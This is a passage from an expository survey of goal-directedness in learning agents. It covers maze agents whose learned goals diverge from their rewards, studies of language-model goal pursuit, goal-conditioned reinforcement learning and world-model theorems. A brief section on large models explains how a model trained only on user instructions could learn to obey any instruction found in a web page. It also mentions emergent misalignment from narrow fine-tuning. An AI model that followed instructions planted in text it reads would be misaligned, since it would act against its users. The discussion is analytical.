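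Rewarding an agent for reaching one object thus led it to rank many objects, including some it had never encountered. The ranking was hard to predict from the reward. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour, a known tendency of the type of image-processing network Brown and Young used.

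Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still tended to go for blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had not rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses went for red objects more strongly but developed a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

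Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and then stops. In a simplified version, suppose the level is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so the second stage, training on red crosses, adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, diamond stays at 1, and cross ends at 0.5, compared with 1 if the system had been trained on red crosses alone.

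The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. When fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of pairs from the training history alone. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 72%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered much less than whether a goal had appeared at all.

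Most agents left most objects alone, but agents whose training goals included more features pursued more kinds of object. Part of this effect could come from the amount of training, since every one-stage agent had seen only two features and had trained for half as many steps as the two-stage agents. Comparing two-stage agents that had seen three features with those that had seen four would remove that difference. Pursuing more kinds of object also doesn't show that an agent was able to do more.

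### In what sense language models have goals

The maze agents received no instructions, so any goal they had came from training. A language model usually gets its goal from the prompt, and researchers can measure how fully it uses its abilities to achieve that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define the measure as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

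where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from random choices, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score the model would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm and its actual towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

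To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the models could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers recorded how accurately a model estimated the height of a single block when that was its whole task, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates that accurate. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances as they worked.

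Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, but developers have since replaced all eight models with much stronger ones. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following a tendency from training to keep its answers short.

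Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in both behaviour and internal activity. They asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and got through. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not fully override this association.

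They also trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal roughly where it was. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been due to an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. However, the model's moves fitted the real grid better overall than the reconstruction, and a faulty reconstruction would match some wrong moves by chance. Altering the internal activity at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, so there is little evidence that the model used the information the probes found.

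Programming provides stronger causal evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct a series of small programming jobs to do in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 *attention heads*, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier text, whose output indicated the next job. From that output alone, they could describe the job correctly about 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied the output into a run in another programming language, the model usually wrote code for the same job in that language. The output therefore represented the job separately from the code needed to do it.

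The model seemed to work out this goal repeatedly, by comparing the list in the prompt with the code it had written so far, rather than storing it. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to a different job about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model has goals on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require an agent to hold a single lasting intention. Either way, the goals came from the prompt, and a different prompt would have replaced them.

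*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that when models were left to choose their own goals, different models showed distinct patterns, and none matched the full range of human exploration. These patterns are signs of tendencies acquired in training, but choices in one task are not evidence of a lasting aim that a model pursues in others.

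### From mazes to large models

The argument about indistinguishable goals applies to systems of any size. Suppose every instruction in a language model's training comes from the user. The rules "do what the user asks" and "follow any instruction in the text" will then earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior when the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction. A larger model might learn either rule, and an observer could not tell which from its skill at following instructions.

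The specific findings from the mazes are less likely to carry over to language models. Brown and Young used one kind of network with 4.8 million parameters, trained each agent only once and tried no more than two stages. Their agents had no prior training, while a language model already knows about a vast range of situations before fine-tuning and can take a new goal from its prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's bias towards the useless key looks like an early preference that persisted, but Arghal and colleagues did not vary the model's training, so they could not determine what caused it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A sum of values for colours and shapes is too simple to predict which subjects will be affected.

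A narrowly trained system's failure to become general is weak evidence against the engineering version of the orthogonality thesis, since the system may never have had the narrow goal it was trained on. But this difference between training objective and learned goal is also a problem for the thesis, because a developer who wanted a paperclip maximiser could not rely on getting one by rewarding paperclips. If all the paperclips in training came from one machine, the agent might learn to keep the machine running, even when it had no wire left to make paperclips.

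## Agents that are given their goal as an input

The CoinRun and maze agents acquired their goals only through training. Developers can instead give an agent a description of its goal along with each observation. This *goal-conditioned agent* can use one network to pursue many goals. Such agents have solved problems that agents with a single built-in goal failed to solve. Pursuing varied goals may help them learn. Another possible reason is that developers usually train them to learn about several goals from each attempt, which gives them much more feedback.

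### One value function for many goals

A *value function* estimates how much discounted reward an agent will collect from a given state $s$ onwards. For an agent with one goal, researchers write it as $V(s)$. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of ten squares and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches square 10, where the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, square 9 has a value of 1, square 8 has 0.9 and square 7 has 0.81. The values rise towards square 10, so the agent can follow them to its goal. But they don't help an agent that has to reach square 2 from further along the corridor, because following them would take it the wrong way.

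Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, added the goal as a second argument:

$$V(s)\quad\longrightarrow\quad V(s,g)$$

In the corridor, $V(8,10)$ and $V(8,6)$ are both 0.9, since each goal is two steps away, while $V(8,2)$ is about 0.59. To train such a function, the researchers factored the observed values into one list of numbers for each state and one for each goal. They then trained a network to produce these lists from the states and goals. The network can produce a list for a goal it wasn't trained on, so it can estimate values for that goal. A policy can also take a goal $g$ as an input, so that $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, becomes $\pi(a\mid s,g)$.

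### Turning a failure into a success

An agent can rarely learn from a goal it almost never reaches. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that lets a goal-conditioned agent learn from its misses. The paper compares this to a hockey player who shoots too far to the right but still learns how to hit a net placed further to the right.

They illustrate it with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and has to turn the row into a target row. It receives −1 for every step that leaves the row different from the target, and 0 for a step that matches it. Suppose the row starts as 0000, the target is 1111 and the agent has four steps:

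| Step | Bit flipped | Row afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Third | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Second | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

An agent whose only goal is 1111 can't learn from this run which actions are better, because every action earned −1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, an estimate of −50 for every action in every state fits the data perfectly. The agent has to reach 1111 by luck before its estimates can improve. That happens quickly with four bits, but a row of 40 bits has more than a trillion possible states.

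*Hindsight experience replay* gets a lesson from the same run in four stages:

1. The agent tries to reach 1111, and the program stores each step together with that goal.
2. The program picks a state that the agent did reach, such as 1100, and stores the steps a second time with 1100 as the goal.
3. It recalculates the rewards for the new goal, so the last step now earns 0.
4. The agent trains on both versions.

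Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not their results. Flipping the second bit of 1000 produces 1100 whatever the agent was trying to do. The method needs an *off-policy* learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal. It also needs the goal to be an input, because otherwise the agent couldn't separate what it learns about reaching 1100 from what it learns about reaching 1111.

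What the network learns about reaching 1100 can still help it reach 1111. After enough relabelled runs, it may learn to flip any bit that differs from the goal, which works for every target. In the experiment, a standard algorithm solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling easily solved rows of up to 50.

### One goal or several for a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. When the target changed from run to run, the standard algorithm solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly.

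The researchers repeated the experiment with the same target in every run. Relabelling again performed much better than the standard algorithm. However, the arm learned faster with varied targets than with one, though it used relabelling in both cases. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore advise training on several goals even if only one matters.

The benefit of relabelling is clear, because the two algorithms pursued the same targets. The benefit of varied targets is less certain, because it rests on a comparison of learning curves, and varied targets probably also sent the arm and the objects to more parts of the table, so the agents learned from different data. However, the agents trained on varied targets had a harder test, since they had to hit many targets and the others only one.

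A later experiment, reported in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), found the opposite effect. It used *contrastive reinforcement learning*, a method without a reward function. One part of the agent, the critic, learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states taken at random from other moments. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. In all three robot-arm tasks and a maze, an agent that always attempted one hard goal had a considerably higher success rate than an agent that attempted a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

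Random movement never achieved the hard goals in 600,000 attempts at each arm task. The single-goal agent first put a lid on a box after 3,197 attempts on average, and first inserted a peg in a hole after 15,895. Before these first successes, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. Liu and colleagues say they lack a clear theoretical explanation for this.

This agent attempted only one goal, but despite the paper's title, the training procedure updated its policy for many goals. Performance fell when the researchers trained the policy on the single goal alone. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about whether an agent should attempt varied goals, but both found that it helps to learn about many outcomes from each attempt.

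### Deceptive objectives

Developers can also give more frequent feedback by rewarding every step towards the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to the target, but the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. Sometimes it learned never to touch the object, because pushing it the wrong way reduced the reward.

An objective is *deceptive* if pursuing improvements on it leads a search into a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

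They tested the idea by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze whose dead ends came close to the exit. In one version, the program selected the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. In the other, called *novelty search*, it ignored the exit and selected robots that finished far from where other robots had finished. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ was

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

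where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. In the maze, $k$ was 15 and the distance was the squared distance between two finishing points. If many robots have already stopped in the same dead end, another one that stops there scores close to zero.

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting networks for closeness to the exit solved it in 3, which was no better than selecting them at random, which solved it in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Novelty search also evolved better two-legged walkers, which covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for walkers selected for distance walked.

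In a large space, a search for new behaviours may keep finding useless ones forever. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and the exit-seeking search in 2, which is not a significant difference. The number of possible behaviours apparently doesn't fully explain this result, because novelty search still worked well in the enclosed maze when the researchers described each robot's path with 400 numbers instead of two. In the enclosed maze, a robot had to get past obstacles to finish somewhere new, while in the open maze it only had to head off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search therefore depends on someone choosing a setting and a measure of behaviour in which new behaviours tend to require useful skills.

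These results are weak evidence that a single goal limits ability. Novelty is also one unchanging rule for scoring robots. In the maze, the robots in both searches had sensors that showed the direction of the exit, and neither search varied where the exit was, so flexible goals cannot explain the difference. The comparison shows that one training signal was much better than another at producing robots that reached the exit. In a companion chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that measuring progress toward an ambitious objective usually does not reveal the steps needed to reach it. The pebble collector of "Reward is enough" may face the same problem. But a capable agent with a map would walk away from the exit to get around a wall, without needing any other goal. Such an agent is possible, although deception makes it hard to train.

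### Very deep networks that learn to reach goals

Most networks in reinforcement learning have only two to five layers, partly because rewards provide so little information for training larger ones. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning to train networks with up to 1,024 layers. The method is *self-supervised*, meaning the training signal comes from the agent's own experience. Any later state in a run can serve as an example of a goal the agent reached, so even a run that misses its goal provides a lot of feedback.

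The researchers measured how many of 1,000 time steps each agent spent near its goal. Increasing the network's depth from 4 to 64 layers raised a simulated humanoid's score from 12.6 to 649, and a four-legged robot's score in a large maze from 61 to 441. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a U-shaped maze.

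Deeper networks also did better on new combinations of start and goal. In one test, every training goal was at most 3 units from the start, but the test goals were up to 6 units away, on the other side of a wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest of these goals, 4 units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest.

To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from that experience. When the collector used a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector used a shallow network, both learners did badly because the collector had explored too little. Performance on these tasks thus depended on both good data and a network large enough to use them. On existing datasets, with no new exploration, the researchers found little evidence that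 depth helped the contrastive method.

Wang and colleagues did not train a comparable agent on one fixed goal, so their results do not show how much flexible goals contributed to the gains. They also found that extra depth did not help two goal-conditioned algorithms that used hindsight relabelling. It did help a simpler one, which imitates recorded actions, in an arm task and a maze. Taking the goal as an input was therefore not enough to make extra depth useful, and the type of training signal also mattered.

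### Agents that follow instructions in games

Goals can also be given in ordinary language. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team fine-tuned a small version of Gemini, the company's language model, mostly on recordings of people playing, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and a program that checks for success.

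Some of the training data came from players relabelling their own actions. They explored a game freely and then described what they had done, and the team used each description as the instruction for those actions. The team also searched recordings for moments when a player happened to complete a checkable task, and used those moments to create new tasks for the agent.

The finished agent followed instructions in games it had never trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. It could follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay training was in English. It could also find a house described as "colored like a ripe tomato".

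Flexible goals cannot explain the improvement over SIMA 1, because SIMA 1 followed instructions too. The main change was that SIMA 2 started from Gemini, which already had broad knowledge of language and images. That knowledge was not enough on its own, since the Gemini models of the time succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in the training games without training on gameplay. SIMA 2's training also weakened some of its other abilities. By the end, its scores were lower than the original model's by a relative 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a science test. The SIMA Team call these losses modest, but they are large enough to matter if the aim is a generally capable system.

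### Comparisons from 2026

The latest work, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), examines how many goals an agent should learn about from each step. It gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk succeeds at the goal of reaching the dentist, and it is also useful experience for later reaching a gym down the same road. Hindsight replay usually picks one or a few such goals to learn from, while the paper's method, LEO, updates the agent's estimates for every goal at once.

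The researchers tested LEO in Craftax, a survival game in which they defined 512 goals, from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final enemy. LEO's network takes only the state as input and produces a value for every combination of goal and action, so one pass through the network can update all 512 goals. Training this way was only 34% slower than updating a single goal, while relabelling each step 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO.

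LEO had a higher average success rate than ordinary goal-conditioned agents on the full set of goals because it did better on the hard ones. But it sometimes did worse on easy goals, and it had no overall advantage in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the network has to divide its capacity among all the goals, even when it is pursuing only one. To address this, they trained a second network that takes the requested goal as an input, and used LEO to guide it. The combined system did well on both easy and hard goals.

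The choice of goals matters as well as the number. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that relabelling with distant goals made agents worse at reaching nearby ones. Replacing goals from the same run with randomly chosen states had a similar effect. In both cases, the goal input had less influence on the agent's actions. This is probably because the same step could lead to many distant goals, so an agent that trains on many such examples may learn to make little use of the goal. In the 2017 robot-arm experiments, too, goals that the arm reached soon afterwards were the most useful for relabelling, and using more than eight of them per step made performance worse.

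*Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) compared a robot policy trained on three tasks with specialist policies of the same design, each trained on one. The tasks were moving an object, grouping objects together and separating them, and a visual prompt specified the general policy's task. The general policy performed about 10% better than the specialists on the first two tasks, but succeeded in 65% of attempts at separating objects, compared with 70% for the specialist. Each task had only 20 trials, so these differences amount to one or two trials each. The comparison was also unequal, because the general policy trained on the data for all three tasks, while each specialist trained only on the data for its own.

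None of these 2026 studies compares goal-conditioned and single-goal training on equal data. Researchers could make this comparison by adapting the shared-record experiment by Wang and colleagues, with one network learning about a single hard goal and an identical network learning about many goals.

### Flexible goals or more signal

The extra signal from relabelling is the better supported explanation. Relabelling helped the robot arm a great deal whether or not its target varied, while attempting varied goals helped in one set of experiments and hurt in another. LEO's results on hard goals also fit this explanation, since every agent in that comparison could be given any of the goals.

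Flexible goals still have a part in this, because the learner must be able to tell which goal each relabelled lesson concerns. But only the training has to be flexible. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues ends by setting the goal input permanently to the one hard goal, $g^*$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s,\,g=g^*)$$

If the goal input is fixed after training, the agent has a single goal but keeps the skills it learned from training on many. A developer could in principle do this with a more general agent by permanently setting its input to "make paperclips". The agent might misinterpret a goal unlike those in its training, but fixing the input would not in itself remove any of its abilities. So even if broad capability requires training on many goals, a finished system with a single goal could still have it.

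An agent can also learn from a failed attempt without a second goal. In the bit-flipping run, an agent whose only goal was 1111 could have learned that flipping the second bit of 1000 produces 1100. If it learned to predict the result of every flip, it would have a world model and could use it to plan a route to 1111 before ever reaching it.

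## What an agent must know to pursue one goal or many

A world model of the bit-flipping task would also let the agent plan a route to any other target row, because the rules for flipping bits don't depend on the target. An agent with only a policy for reaching 1111 can't do this, because its network turns each row directly into a choice of bit and was trained only to make choices that lead to 1111. How far a narrow goal limits an agent's knowledge therefore depends on how the developer built the agent and how much the goal requires it to know.

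### Agents with and without separate parts

A planning agent can have three separate parts: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a search procedure that proposes sequences of actions, and a reward function that scores the predicted results. Such an agent is *factored*, meaning a developer can replace one part and keep the others. Suppose a household robot's world model predicts what happens when the robot lifts a plate or opens a cupboard. If the developer replaces a reward for clean dishes with a reward for a laid table, those predictions remain just as accurate.

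A policy that learns directly from reward mixes the three together in one set of weights. Training a policy to wash dishes changes the weights only in ways that help get dishes clean. The finished policy may carry every plate to the sink, even when somebody wants the table laid, and no part of it can be extracted and reused as general knowledge about plates.

Developers still build such policies because planning takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions at each step, a ten-step plan has $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. Good search procedures skip most of them, but a trained policy picks its next action in one pass through the network. That speed is worth the lost flexibility for a robot that will only ever wash dishes.

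Many systems combine knowledge useful for many goals with knowledge useful for only one. AlphaZero searches using the exact rules of chess, which would still hold if its goal became to lose. But its learned estimates of which positions are promising would then mislead the search. A world model can also be narrow if its only training signal is the reward for one task.

A developer may be able to build an agent for any goal without any of those agents being able to switch goals. For example, a developer with one policy for washing dishes and another for laying tables can choose either goal at design time, but neither policy can change its goal at run time. To switch goals at run time, an agent has to store information that its present goal doesn't need, in case a later goal does, and it has to do without shortcuts that work for only one goal. The paperclip maximiser doesn't have to meet these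 requirements, because its goal only has to be chosen at design time.

### Which distinctions survive training

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a precise account of what a model can afford to ignore. An *encoding* sorts the possible states of the world into groups that the model treats alike. With a given encoding, the lowest average penalty that a language model can reach is

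$$L^*=H(Y\mid C,W)+I(Y;W\mid C,X)$$

where $Y$ is the next token, $C$ is the text so far, $W$ is the state of the world and $X$ is the group to which the encoding assigns that state. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the exact state. The second is the extra penalty for lumping together states in which the text continues differently.

Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that any text asking about the weather continues with the correct word for it. A model that does not distinguish rain from sunshine can at best give each word a probability of one half, which adds about 0.69 to its loss on every such text. If one text in a thousand asks about the weather, the model's average loss rises by about 0.0007. If no text does, its loss does not rise at all. Dalla Riva proves that the simplest encoding with no added loss keeps all the distinctions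 that the training tasks test and no others.

A model discards distinctions because of pressure towards simplicity, such as a limit on network size. The objective alone doesn't cause this, since the model could keep further distinctions without increasing its penalty. Dalla Riva shows that pressure towards simplicity tends to remove the distinctions that bring the least gain.

The proof describes the best possible encoding, which real training may not find, and the experiments used very small models. Their "states of the world" were languages, and the training text came from translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. As the range of contexts grew, the number of language groups a perfect predictor had to distinguish rose from one to five. The scoring rule stayed the same, so the extra knowledge came from more varied text.

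### A theorem about broad goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep looking at the world instead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't be true of an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions;
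- the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change;
- the agent sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice when the history and the goal are the same.

Researchers use "world model" loosely, for things that range from video generators to learned simulators (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Richens and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a set of estimates with a limit on how wrong they can be. For each combination of state, action and next state, the set contains an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that taking the action in that state leads to that next state.

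The goals consist of sub-goals, each of which specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A *composite goal* consists of one or more sequences of sub-goals, and the agent achieves it by completing any one sequence in order. The *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, if a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by carrying out twenty steps correctly or find an engineer and report the fault, its goal has a depth of 20.

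The *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every composite goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Under these conditions, and for $n$ greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability that satisfies

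$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Take an action that works half the time, so that $P=0.5$, and an agent with $\delta=0.1$. At a depth of 51, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105. At a depth of 201, it is at most $\sqrt{0.5/180}$, or about 0.053. The limit for other values is:

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth 51 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
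| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.050 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on very long goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a 0.01 probability of breaking a plate, the permitted error in the agent's estimate of that probability is about 0.0105 at a depth of 201 with $\delta=0.1$, so an agent that treated the breakage as impossible would be within the limit.

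### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an observer wants to find the probability that a robot will grip a cup successfully. The observer gives the robot a composite goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then grip the cup successfully at most $k$ times in 25 attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed more than $k$ times. The robot can't do both, so the first button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. Each attempt has two sub-goals, reaching the cup and getting the specified result, and pressing the button is one more, so the composite goal has a depth of 51.

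The observer then repeats the offer with higher and higher values of $k$. The better bet is "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and "at most $k$" when $k$ is high. The value at which the robot changes buttons is close to the number of successes it should expect.

If the true probability is 0.5, the chance of at most 11 successes in 25 is about 0.345, compared with 0.655 for more than 11. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can't choose the worse bet, which would win only about half as often as the better one. At $k=12$ the two bets are equally good, and at $k=13$ "at most" is clearly better. So the robot must switch buttons at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. Both are much closer to 0.5 than the theorem guarantees.

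The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result without access to the agent's internal workings. Each probability takes only $n$ such bets to estimate, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every conceivable goal. In principle, the estimates are also enough to plan for goals that nobody has tested.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It worked fairly well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. With bets at a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model that is already there. It doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model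 acquire a hidden one.

### Many goals that need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that even perfect choices by *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the next state, reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

If two buttons each turn on a lamp with probability 0.9, an agent that always presses the left one does as well as possible. The same is true if both probabilities are 0.2. The agent therefore doesn't need to know which probability applies, and an observer can't tell from watching it press the button. The proof extends this to any set of immediate goals by constructing environments in which all actions have the same effects.

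A myopic agent can have a very large number of goals, one for each set of next states, so having many goals is not enough to make a world model necessary. The goals must also depend on what happens over several steps, because only such goals require the agent to compare how likely different courses of action are to succeed.

### What later work changed

Two papers have relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state, if the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin over every bet would have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also replaces the bets with simpler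 ones, each a choice between two sequences of sub-goals.

In the extension to partial sight, the agent has no deadline, so after placing its bet it can complete the attempts by moving at random. It only needs to know which bet is better. As Cifuentes acknowledges, a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The goals must also refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could succeed without knowing anything about its surroundings.

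*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure. This requirement is much more realistic, since a real agent is likely to do very badly at some goal. The result is also weaker, because it limits only the model's average error, so an agent could be badly wrong about a few transitions if it was accurate about the rest.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct criticism. It proves that for any imperfect memoryless agent and any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal on which the agent fails more often than that rate. This undermines the suggestion that longer goals alone could yield an arbitrarily accurate model, though it doesn't contradict the theorem at a fixed depth. The proof covers only agents whose choices depend on just the present state and the goal. Such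 agents can't keep track of which sub-goals they have completed, so agents with memory may do better.

Lu and colleagues argue that agents know some parts of their environment better than others, and they check this knowledge one transition at a time. Their method gives a tighter guarantee when the failure rate is low. In their test environment, it reduced the permitted error at a depth of 100 from 5.31% to 0.67%. In a maze with 625 squares, an agent's performance varied with where objects were placed. It took nearly the best route when a key and a door were at places where its knowledge had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at places that had failed. The check is hard to use in practice because the tester must already know the true transition probabilities or have good estimates of them.

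### What an agent with one goal has to know

The theorem shows that an agent needs a world model to succeed at a wide range of goals, but an agent with only one goal could have a world model too. For example, a factored planner with a permanent reward for clean dishes could have an excellent model of the whole house. The betting method couldn't reveal that model, because the method works by changing the agent's goal.

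The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a single-goal agent has a model. Nayebi states more generally that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If a dish-washing robot never has to open the garage, its success with dishes can't prove that it knows what is in there.

But pursuing a single goal can require as much knowledge as pursuing many. Suppose the cup-gripping robot is a contestant on a game show, and its only goal is to win. A screen shows a different bet in each round, and the robot wins if it gets the result that goes with the button it chose. To do nearly as well as possible in every round, it must know the probability of a successful grip about as accurately as before. The bets, which are separate goals in the theorem, are here different situations in which the robot pursues one goal.

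*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about memory that applies even when an agent has only one goal. For example, two buildings might contain identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. The agent isn't told which building it is in, though it may have passed a clue on the way, such as the colour of a carpet. To do well in both buildings, it must remember something that tells them apart, because the same junction requires different actions.

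The theorem sets a threshold for "does well". Let $\rho$ be the minimum chance that a good policy reaches the junction, $T$ the latest step at which it arrives, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\Delta$ the loss from turning the wrong way. The memories must differ if the agent's expected score is within

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\Delta$$

of the best possible score in both buildings. If the agent always reaches the junction at step 5, the exit is worth 1, a wrong turn ends its chances and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best possible score is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The threshold is about 0.295. That makes sense, because an agent that had forgotten the clue could average 0.295 in each building by guessing, but could not do better than that in both.

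This knowledge may still be limited. The agent must remember which building it is in, but it doesn't need to know what lies beyond the wrong turning. To show that memory contains a fuller model of what each action does, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the memory holds enough information to estimate success at a set of extra test goals.

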